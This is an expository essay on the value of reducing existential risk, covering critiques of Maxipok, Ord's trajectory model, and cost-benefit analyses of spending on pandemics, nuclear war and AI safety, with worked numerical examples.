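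Alexandrie and Eden present this as an illustration. It depends on a model of modern families holding indefinitely, while reaching 10^24 lives would require humanity to expand far beyond Earth. If people spread until they run out of energy or habitable planets, the Malthusian model may apply again, in which case their descendants would fill the available space whether or not the donor saves those lives now. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that such futures could account for most of the expected value even if they are unlikely, because they may contain most of the people.

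### Faster growth and uncertain risk

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes a similar argument about value. Even a civilisation that was sure to destroy itself after 10,000 years might first create immense value, for instance by running huge numbers of happy digital minds. Suppose risk stays at 20 percent per century, but every century after this one is worth a million times v. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent is then worth about 80,000v, instead of 0.1v. High risk still matters, because humanity may not survive until the value of a century increases. If the increase comes only after 50 centuries, the same cut is worth about 1.5v.

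Uncertainty about the annual risk also affects estimates of humanity's chance of long-term survival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, compares two estimates by economists. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If each rate is equally likely to be right, and Ng's is exactly a tenth of Stern's, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 18 percent. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4 percent. The lower rate matters more over long periods because humanity is very unlikely to survive them if the higher rate is correct.

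Uncertainty about the level of risk doesn't change the value of a proportional cut in the simple model, where it is fv at any risk, but it matters a great deal once value grows. Under quadratic growth, someone certain that the risk is 20 percent a century should value a 10 percent cut at 4.5v. If they are only 99 percent sure of this and give a 1 percent chance to a risk of 0.02 percent, the average rises to about 50,000v. Almost all of that comes from the case where humanity is already quite safe. In that case, a 10 percent cut lowers the risk by only 0.002 percentage points, and it may be hard to find a project that achieves even that.

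A stronger pessimistic argument is that risk is high now but might become very low later. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10 percent chance that humanity can ever bring risk close to zero and, if it can, a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together, these guesses reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives falls to 10^14, which is still 25,000 times Thorstad's four billion. The total would fall to four billion only if the chance of reaching lasting safety were about one in 2.5 million.

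That much confidence that humanity will never be safe is hard to justify, and so are the 10 percent guesses. A reader commenting on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that, with these guesses, the case for reducing risk requires a funder to believe that some technology, such as superintelligent AI, could remove almost all other dangers. Many people don't believe this. Thorstad grants that reducing risk could be astronomically valuable even for a pessimist if the danger soon falls to a very low level and stays there, but he doubts the arguments that it will.

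## Improving the future that survives

Thorstad thinks the future may be short, and so doubts that survival should come first. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi raise a similar doubt while accepting that the future may be immense. They argue that because it may be so large, a small but lasting improvement to it can be worth as much as a cut in the risk of losing it.

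### Survival and quality in one formula

Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K the expected value of the future if none does. The subscript b marks the baseline and x marks the action. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action's impact is PxKx − PbKb, which is the same as

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the value of a better chance of survival, and the second is the value of a better future if humanity survives. The foundation's disease-detection network has only the first kind of value, 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the institutional reform has only the second, 0.80 × 2 = 1.6. A project that did both would be worth 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62, slightly more than the sum of the two, because humanity would be more likely to survive to enjoy the improvement.

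How an action's value divides between the two terms depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, about whether to prevent extinction or improve the future. MacAskill pointed out that if a civilisation run by AI counts as surviving, most work on AI safety improves the surviving future instead of preventing extinction. Classifying the work this way doesn't change its total value.

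The two terms can also pull in opposite directions. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, with a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 percent worse at every later time. If a surviving future is worth 1 at baseline and there are no other risks, the world government's impact is

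(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Someone who follows Maxipok should support the world government, because it makes an existential catastrophe less likely and a 5 percent loss is too small to count as one. But the world government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

The break-even loss is 1 percent, the same as the risk removed. Other dangers don't change this, because they shrink the expected gain and the expected loss by the same proportion. The break-even loss rises with the risk removed, so if the world government removed the whole one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for the next hundred years, it would be worth having even if it made the future 16 percent worse. A temporary loss also counts for less. If later generations restored their freedoms before a fifth of the future's value had been realized, the 5 percent loss would come to less than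 1 percent of the whole, and the world government would be the better choice.

### Dichotomy

It is safe to ignore the second term only if it is always tiny. It would be under an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, likely futures cluster around two levels of value, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do can move a future out of these clusters. The only way to add much value is then to shift probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

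The good cluster has to be very narrow for this to work. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, every surviving future is worth between 97 and 100, and the chance of survival is 80 percent. Raising the value of the surviving future from 97 to 99 would add 1.6 units of expected value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add only 0.97. MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of Maxipok allows a small gap between an action's total impact and its impact through survival alone. In the decisions that matter most for the long term, an action that achieves, say, 90 percent of the greatest possible impact should also achieve at least 88 percent of it through survival alone.

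MacAskill and Assadi think there are serious arguments for Dichotomy, and they examine three, although it looks doubtful at first sight. If one person ruled the world forever, for example, the result could be anything from terrible to superb, depending on what that person wanted.

**Convergence.** The first is Bostrom's suggestion that good enough civilisations end up close to the best course. As MacAskill and Assadi understand it, a society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90 percent. They use the term "basin of attraction", by analogy with a planet's gravity, for the range of societies that would be drawn towards that course.

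An immortal dictator might not take part in a moral convergence. Such a ruler could discover what is morally best and not care, or could avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Cultural evolution might push all societies towards one form, but people who understood that pressure could cooperate to resist it.

A more careful argument for convergence starts from the idea that very rich people run out of selfish wants but may still wish to do good. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. They spend their first 1,000 units on themselves, because each adds more utility than the thousandth it would add if spent on doing good, and they spend the rest on doing good. With a million units, they spend 99.9 percent on doing good, even though they care about it only weakly. If future people are rich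 enough, nearly all resources might go to moral purposes.

Some selfish desires have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. If many people want to be the richest person alive, they can compete without limit, even though each would stop on reaching the top. People who spend nearly everything on moral purposes may also be wrong about morality. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of building endless temples to a favoured god. The wealthier people are, the more it matters which moral views they hold.

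**Bounded value.** Perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. In one such future, a hundred billion people live on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it, free and wonderfully happy, with almost no suffering. Few people would trade that future for a 99.9 percent chance of extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better, which suggests that it already has a large share of all the value there could be.

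One way to model this is to let value be tanh(W), where W is total well-being. This function rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. If the happy future has W = 2, its value is 0.96. Ten times as much well-being would raise the value to almost exactly 1, an increase of less than 4 percent.

The limit has to be low enough that surviving futures can't differ greatly in value, but far enough above the world's current level that survival can still add much. The model also makes the value of an action today depend on how many people lived in ancient societies, or on other planets, since all of them count towards W. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. They add that if the universe already contains a vast amount of well-being, people on Earth can change W only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range. Someone who accepts the limit should then act much like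 someone who rejects it.

Suffering raises a further problem because its badness does not seem to have a matching limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Suppose a civilisation is heading for a hell, and a new technology would either end the civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times larger. Using the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten. If badness has no limit, terrible futures vary widely in value, and making them less terrible could be very important.

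Limiting how good the future can be, but not how bad, could even make survival bad in expectation. People could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is near the limit of goodness, a universe filled with suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. That outcome outweighs all the good futures unless its probability is below one in 10^22. Someone who adopted bounded value to defend Maxipok could therefore end up favouring extinction.

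**Extreme best uses.** The third argument assumes that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other. If pleasure is what matters, for instance, the best use might be to fill the universe with the computers that produce the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that did anything else would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether the best use is more than a thousand times as good as the average of the other uses that a future civilisation is likely to choose.

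Future people will choose how to use resources, so only the uses they are likely to choose matter here. The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless does not by itself show that valuable ones are unlikely. Car companies make working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the senses often respond to the logarithm of a stimulus, so a light has to become many times brighter to seem a little brighter, and pleasure may behave similarly. Most people also seem to prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with neutral years otherwise. This preference implies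 that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as those moments. However, evolution did not select humans for joy, and other beings might be capable of much more. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

Even if the third argument is right, it may not strengthen the case for preventing pandemics and asteroid strikes. A civilisation that survives but misses the best use of its resources would have lost almost all its potential, which could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Maxipok would then mostly concern what survivors do with the universe.

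Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker who took part in the 2025 debate, argued for a similar view using an example with a 90 percent chance of extinction, in which an ordinary surviving future is worth 1 and the best attainable one 1,000. The baseline expected value is 0.1. Making survival certain would raise it to 1, a gain of 0.9. Making sure that any surviving future is the best one would raise it to 100, a gain of 99.9. John concluded that preventing extinction should take priority only if it is ten times more tractable than improving the surviving future, but his numbers imply that it would have to be about 110 times more tractable.

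Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, called the figure of 1,000 arbitrary, and John agreed. Colbourn also argued that reaching the best future would require people to control a superintelligent AI, which nobody has shown to be possible. If extinction is only a few years away, work on values will not have time to take effect.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi also have two objections to Dichotomy that apply whichever argument supports it. One is that different groups may divide the universe's resources among themselves. Suppose one group would use its share in the best possible way and the others would produce nothing of value. If this group controls 30 percent of the resources, the future is worth 30 on a scale of 100. With an 80 percent chance of survival, raising the group's share to 31 percent adds 0.8 to the expected value, while raising the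 chance of survival by one percentage point adds only 0.3. Yet a one-point change in the group's share is far too small to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

Division could instead make the future harder to improve if there were a huge number of groups. Their differences might average out, so that nearly all surviving futures had about the same value. An action would then have to change what the groups value on average, which might be harder than helping one group gain a slightly larger share.

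The other objection is that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true. If some plausible theories put futures into two clusters and others spread them out, averaging the theories leaves many futures in the middle. This is enough to rule out focusing only on survival, but not enough to make improvement the better choice. If Dichotomy is true, the foundation's reform achieves nothing, so doubt about Dichotomy affects the comparison in the same way as doubt about persistence. The reform beats the network only if the probability that Dichotomy is false exceeds 62.5 percent.

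That calculation assumes that a surviving future is worth the same whether Dichotomy is true or not. If it is worth ten times as much when Dichotomy is true, the network's expected value at even odds is 5.5 and the reform's is 0.8. People who think that the best uses of resources are extremely good might make this argument. MacAskill and Assadi object that anyone who gives extra weight to the theory that the best use is a thousand times better than the rest should give still more to the theory that it is a hundred thousand times better, or ten billion times. These theories don't become unlikely fast enough to offset their growing stakes, so the expected value has no limit.

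Hutchinson's argument from lasting effects does not depend on Dichotomy. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two replies to arguments of this kind. The first is that values and institutions may become permanent this century, although how long such effects would last is disputed. The second is that if the effects of everything except extinction fade, people should follow a narrower rule than Maxipok and maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed everyone might build such a civilisation itself, so the narrower rule gives little reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ord put that work at the top of his priorities in *The Precipice*.

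MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long term to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. These include decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and how widely countries and companies share power over advanced AI. Some strategies would improve these decisions and others would postpone them, for instance by temporarily banning claims to other planets or by requiring governments to renew major treaties. The foundation's network raises expected value by 1.25 percent and its reform by 2 percent, so both pass the 0.1 percent test. The test is useful for finding candidates, but the foundation still has to rank them.

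### The future as a curve

Improvements differ in how their value grows with the size of the future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the total value of the future is the area under the curve. This works only if one can assign value to particular times and add it up, which excludes, for example, the view that what matters is the average well-being of everyone who will ever live.

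He considers four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement shifts it to the left, so that everything happens sooner. A speed-up compresses it, so that progress is permanently faster. A gain raises it by the same amount at every time, and an enhancement raises it by the same percentage. The effect of advancements and speed-ups depends on whether humanity's end comes at a fixed date, as with the death of the Sun, or comes sooner when progress does, as with a disaster caused by a future technology.

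The formulas use only four quantities: the future's length T and its value per year now (v₀), at the end (v₁) and on average (v̄). In the worked examples below, the future lasts a million years and value rises steadily from 1 a year to 19, so the average is 10 and the total is 10 million.

| Change | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | (v₁ − v₀)d; one year adds 18 | −v₀d; one year loses 1 |
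| Speed-up by a factor g | (v₁ − v̄)(1 − 1/g)T; 1% adds about 90,000 | −v̄(1 − 1/g)T; 1% loses about 99,000 |
| Gain of h a year | hT; 0.01 a year adds 10,000 | does not apply |
| Enhancement by a factor g | (g − 1)v̄T; 1% adds 100,000 | does not apply |
| Chance of survival multiplied by g | (g − 1)v̄T; 1% adds 100,000 | does not apply |

An advancement is worth so little because it only skips a year at today's level and adds one at the final level. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses a year. A speed-up has the same problem on a larger scale, since people spend less time in every stage of history. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that the case for faster progress is weak until people know whether it would also hasten the end. He suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others instead.

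If the same rise in value took a billion years instead of a million, the one-year advancement would still add 18, but everything else in the table would be worth a thousand times more. If every later year were a thousand times better, the gain would still add only 10,000. The value of enhancements and of survival grows with the length and quality of the future, so the future's size cancelled when the foundation compared the reform with the network.

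Like the delays Bostrom considered, a year's advance adds little to the value of a long future. In the worked example, it is worth the same as multiplying the chance of survival by 1.0000018. Ord thinks an improvement in survival of about one in a million is much easier to achieve than a year's advance, which might take a year's effort from everyone alive.

A true enhancement must also be one that would never have happened otherwise. Most discoveries fail this test, because someone else would have made them later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once and may have made a more lasting difference. In the worked example, the value of a 1 percent enhancement falls from 100,000 to 109 if it would have come about anyway after 10,000 years, because the early years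 are worth so much less than the later ones. Preventing an existential catastrophe largely avoids this problem. Ord thinks enhancements are most likely to pass the test if they improve humanity's values before those values become fixed.

### Can people change the future's quality?

A strategy can be important in the formula and still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to carry it out. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the forum user OscarD argued that more people want to prevent extinction than want to improve the distant future. Preventing extinction should therefore be easier, but work on improvement should be more neglected, so early efforts could achieve more.

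MacAskill agreed, and thought that neglect mattered more. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a disaster that kills every American should be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. He did not expect governments to spend that much, but expected spending to rise as the dangers became clearer. By contrast, hardly anyone cares how people will use resources outside the Solar System. Tremlett doubted the trillion-dollar figure because officials designed the value of a statistical life for much smaller choices.

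MacAskill also pointed out that work on engineered pathogens and AI takeover had seemed hopeless a decade earlier, with almost nowhere to donate or find a job, and that dozens of organisations now do it. That is good evidence that a neglected field can grow, but weaker evidence that it will achieve its aims, since an organisation can hire people and publish research without making a catastrophe less likely.

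John described attempts to change the long-term future as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this description cynical and oversimplified. Rival governments can agree that they don't want the world to end, but will find it much harder to agree on whose values should last. John still thought such attempts might face little competition if they left today's distribution of power alone, because very few people are trying to control the distant future.

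Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, suggested that one person may be more likely to shift humanity's lasting values slightly than to determine whether it survives. He also favoured improvement on moral grounds, holding that creating happy people does not make the world better, but that if people are going to exist, their lives should go well. On this view, preventing extinction helps the billions alive today, whereas improving the future could help far more people. MacAskill objected that almost anything people do now changes who will be born, so the improvement would not benefit the people who would otherwise have lived. St Jules replied that some versions of his view still count it as better if happier people exist in place of less happy ones.

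Other critics defended Maxipok itself. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, complained that MacAskill and Assadi had replaced Bostrom's rule of thumb with a much stronger claim that needed an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy. A rule of thumb can fail in the world-government case and still give better answers overall than any other simple rule. Before giving it up, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, as well as proof that they exist.

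He found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggested that most of the ways humanity could get permanently stuck with less than the best future would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. These would count as existential catastrophes, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He accepted some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not. The disagreement is then about how common moderate, permanent losses are. Maxipok will seldom mislead people if such losses are rare, but often if the 5 percent loss in the world-government case is typical.

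A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that people don't know how to reduce existential risk. Stopping AI development might reduce it, but so might continuing in the hope that careful developers solve the safety problems before reckless ones build something dangerous. The second term of the formula has the same difficulty. A campaign for a permanent institution could entrench a bad one, which would make Kx − Kb negative.

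## Ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people alive now

Extinction would kill everyone alive today, and governments already have a way to value a lower risk of death. A government can therefore spend money on preventing catastrophes without first deciding how long humanity will last or how good the future will be. Some economists and philosophers think governments should compare strategies this way and need not count distant generations.

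The method starts from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Economists ask them in surveys, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and the extra pay they want for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $11 million for a measure that saves one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $11 million. This is not the price of a particular person's life, since hardly anyone would agree to die for that amount.

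MacAskill uses this method to estimate that a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a disaster that kills every American is worth over $1 trillion. Valuing 330 million American lives at $11 million each gives a total of about $3.6 quadrillion, so the cut is worth about $3.6 trillion. That is roughly 13 percent of annual US GDP, and it leaves out people in other countries and people not yet born.

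### A package for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they take Ord's estimates of a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

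Their package would run for a decade:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccine prototypes, protective equipment and other measures from the 2023 federal budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors water and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
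| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley use a cautious cost estimate of $400 billion for the package and assume that it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. About four fifths of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

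With less cautious inputs, the ratio of benefit to cost is much higher. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the package's effect on risk. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious inputs, the break-even reduction is 0.062 points, about one thirtieth of the risk they estimate for the decade. That seems achievable if they are right about the risk. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would mean removing more than a quarter of their estimated risk, which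 is a lot to expect from measures whose effects experts dispute, especially for nuclear weapons.

But the case for most of the package doesn't depend on these guesses. Measures against pandemics account for about $30 billion a year, nearly 94 percent of the itemised cost. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1 percent, and cutting it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. So a government that thinks extinction is too speculative to plan for could still buy most of the package.

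### The cost of a year of life

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the value of preventing extinction on the view that creating happy people has no value. He estimated that the 7.6 billion people then alive would lose 247 billion years of life, close to Bostrom's figure of 240 billion. He assumed that the risk of extinction is 1 percent over the century, spread evenly, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. Using ranges around the inputs, he estimated a cost of between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200.

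This is well below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care, but about 90 times the $100 benchmark that Thorstad took from the best global health charities. Lewis concluded that, on this view, reducing extinction risk is a good buy but probably not the best one. Thorstad's argument has little force here, because people alive now would lose their remaining decades in an extinction whether or not humanity would otherwise have died out a few centuries later.

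Different inputs easily overturn the result. A commenter on the post supposed a 1-in-10 risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of research that removes a hundredth of that risk. The research would save eight million lives in expectation at $125 each, far less than the commenter's figure of $3,000 to $7,000 to save a life by preventing malaria. Lewis thought his own figures were on the low side of what people in the field believed, and that most disagreement about cost-effectiveness is over facts like these rather than the ethics of future people.

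The result also depends on who pays. About one in 23 of the people in Lewis's calculation are American. If the United States paid the whole bill and counted only American years of life, the mean cost would rise to over $200,000 a year of life, which fails the $100,000 test. Each country then has a reason to let others pay, although all of them would gain if they shared the cost.

### Growth against risk

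The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is the text of the Giblin Lecture by Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and government minister. Leigh treats survival as a global public good that markets and governments undersupply. A company that builds a more capable AI keeps much of the profit, while the benefit of making it safer goes mostly to other people. Voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster. Leigh wants economists to judge a new technology by its effect on the hazard rate as well as on productivity. A country that doubles both its income and its extinction risk is much worse off than its national accounts suggest, because they leave out the risk.

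Leigh thinks future lives have value, but he stresses that the case for spending doesn't depend on them. His main evidence is a 2025 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who used the value of a statistical life to calculate how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. Leigh reports that some versions of the model justify spending 1 percent of GDP every year even though they give future generations no weight. Jones's baseline version for people who care only about themselves justifies spending more than 8 percent. Jones compares this with the roughly 4 percent of GDP that the United States in effect gave up to limit deaths from COVID-19.

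Jones had also written a paper in 2024 on how much risk to accept in exchange for faster growth from AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend that work. They imagine a benevolent planner who can refuse transformative AI, meaning AI that does all economically valuable work better than people. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no risk. With it, consumption grows by perhaps 30 percent a year, but there is a probability p that the AI takes over and everyone dies at once. The planner is indifferent when

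value without AI = (1 − p) × value with safe AI.

The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula in which the utility of consuming C is (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), and θ measures aversion to risk. When θ is 1, the formula becomes ln C, which grows without limit. When θ is 1.5, utility stays below 2 however much people consume. Death and bare subsistence (C = 1) both have a utility of 0.

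Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave. With a 3 percent discount rate, the planner should then accept AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent, because the future without AI is already worth 99.72 percent of the future with it. If θ is 1, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45 percent. The growth rate matters much less. With θ at 1.5, raising growth from 5 to 40 percent raises the limit only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent.

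Another assumption matters a good deal and is easier to miss. Working backwards through the formula, these results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If they consumed only 100 times as much, they would have more to gain from growth and the planner should accept more risk:

| Risk aversion θ | Highest acceptable risk, in the paper | The same if people consume 100 times subsistence |
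|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

So the advice to refuse a risk of a few percent holds only if utility levels off and people today are already close to the top of the curve. Jones's 2024 paper, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, found the same dependence on whether utility has a limit. It also considered an AI that cures diseases, which is a reason to accept more risk because living people then gain extra years as well as extra consumption. (Bostrom's work on when existing people should want superintelligence turns on a similar trade.)

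Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody can stop it. They set θ to 1, which keeps the answer low. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever. With safe AI, utility averages about 20.8 over the discounted future, so a 10 percent chance of losing it lowers expected utility by about 2.1. Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption leaves one eighth, which also lowers utility by about 2.1, because ln 8 is 2.08.

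A sacrifice of seven eighths is less strange in this model than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth consumption would recover in about seven years. Taxpayers today can't expect so fast a recovery. Seven eighths is also the most the planner would give up for complete safety, and nobody knows whether any amount of money could buy that. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and their model supports spending more than the tiny share of output it now receives. But the model can't show what the next billion dollars would achieve, a question Shulman and Thornley at least try to answer.

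### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

A society that would pay 60 percent of its income to avoid one disaster and 50 percent to avoid another cannot pay for both. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a problem arises even when the total cost is well below the society's income. Even if averting each disaster is worth its cost on its own, averting all of them may be a mistake.

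In the paper's simplest example, society consumes 1 unit today and 1 unit at a later date. Two disasters are certain to happen at the later date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so both together leave a quarter of it. Welfare is the sum of −1/C over the two dates, where C is consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. Averting a disaster costs 35 percent of consumption at both dates.

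| Disasters averted | Welfare before paying | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −5 |
| One | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | −2 | −4.73 |

Society does best by averting exactly one of the two disasters, and it doesn't matter which. Each is worth averting when considered separately, because society would pay up to 40 percent of its consumption to avert either one. But after averting one, society is poorer by the cost and safer at the later date, and would pay only 33 percent of its remaining consumption to avert the second. It would also have paid only 33 percent to avert the first if the second had never been a threat. Averting either disaster is therefore worth more while the other remains a threat.

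Starting with the worst disaster and working down the list doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Martin and Pindyck, averting a large disaster costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Averting either of two smaller disasters costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. Society should avert the large one if it can avert only one, but if it can avert as many as it likes, it should avert the two smaller ones and not the large one.

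These effects disappear when θ is 1, and they are negligible when the projects are few and cheap. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, or about 0.15 percent of American output, so it would hardly change what else the country can afford. But the sacrifices in Growiec and Prettner's model are so large that a planner could not make one for AI and then another for pandemics.

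The disasters in Martin and Pindyck's example destroy consumption but leave everyone alive. The effect is reversed for two hazards that could each kill everyone. If each has a 50 percent chance of doing so, removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and then removing the other raises it from 50 to 100 percent, so the second removal is worth twice as much as the first. The difference is slight when the risks are only a few percent.

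Measures against the same hazard, by contrast, tend to reduce each other's benefits. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research halves the first chance, and better detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point. A funder who added up their separate benefits would wrongly expect the two together to remove the whole risk.

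### From small risks to the death of everyone

Tremlett reasonably doubted that the value of a statistical life, which comes from choices about small risks, applies to extinction. Taken literally, a value of $11 million implies that Americans would pay $3.6 quadrillion to escape certain death, which is more than 130 years of US output. People who would pay $1,100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death cannot pay 10,000 times as much to avoid certain death.

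This objection is weak against Shulman and Thornley, whose package costs about $120 per American per year and lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points over ten years. That is a reduction of about 1 in 20,000 a year, well within the range that economists study. The objection is much stronger when a model covers risks of 10 percent or more, so Growiec and Prettner calculate a share of consumption, which can't exceed 100 percent, instead of multiplying lives by dollars.

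A risk that everyone shares may not be just the sum of everyone's separate risks. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a chance of their own death more readily than an equal chance of human extinction, because when one person dies others live on and have children. Economists can't infer how much people would mind everyone dying together from the jobs they choose or the smoke alarms they buy. If people mind it more, figures based on those choices undervalue protection against extinction. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their own model enters "uncharted territory" by assuming that θ, which economists estimate partly from how people spread their spending over time, also describes humanity's attitude to extinction.

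Discounting is a smaller problem over ten years than over centuries. At 7 percent a year, it halves the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package, which still passes a cost-benefit test. Leigh accepts discount rates of 3 to 5 percent for income but objects to them for lives, because at 5 percent one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with θ at 1.5, a planner with a 3 percent discount rate would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone in 196 years. At 0.2 percent, the planner would accept it only if extinction were more than 3,500 years away. A high discount rate therefore favours strategies against near-term dangers, such as the next pandemic, over slower work on institutions.

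### What drops out with future people

Leaving out future generations changes which strategies look best, as well as how much to spend on them. Ord estimates that over the next hundred years, AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nuclear war has a 0.1 percent chance. Someone who puts humanity's survival first should therefore value removing a tenth of the AI risk 100 times as highly as removing a tenth of the nuclear risk. But Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. If such a war would kill as many people as an AI catastrophe, someone who counts only present lives should value removing a tenth of the AI risk only twice as highly as removing a tenth of the risk of nuclear war.

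Refuges lose the most value from this change. A bunker that keeps a few thousand people alive to rebuild civilisation might save nearly all of the future, but it saves almost nobody living now. The foundation's institutional reform from the earlier example also loses nearly all its value if its benefits come mainly after everyone now alive has died. Leigh accepts that caring only about existing people has this result, though he finds it hard to believe that future lives worth living have no moral value.

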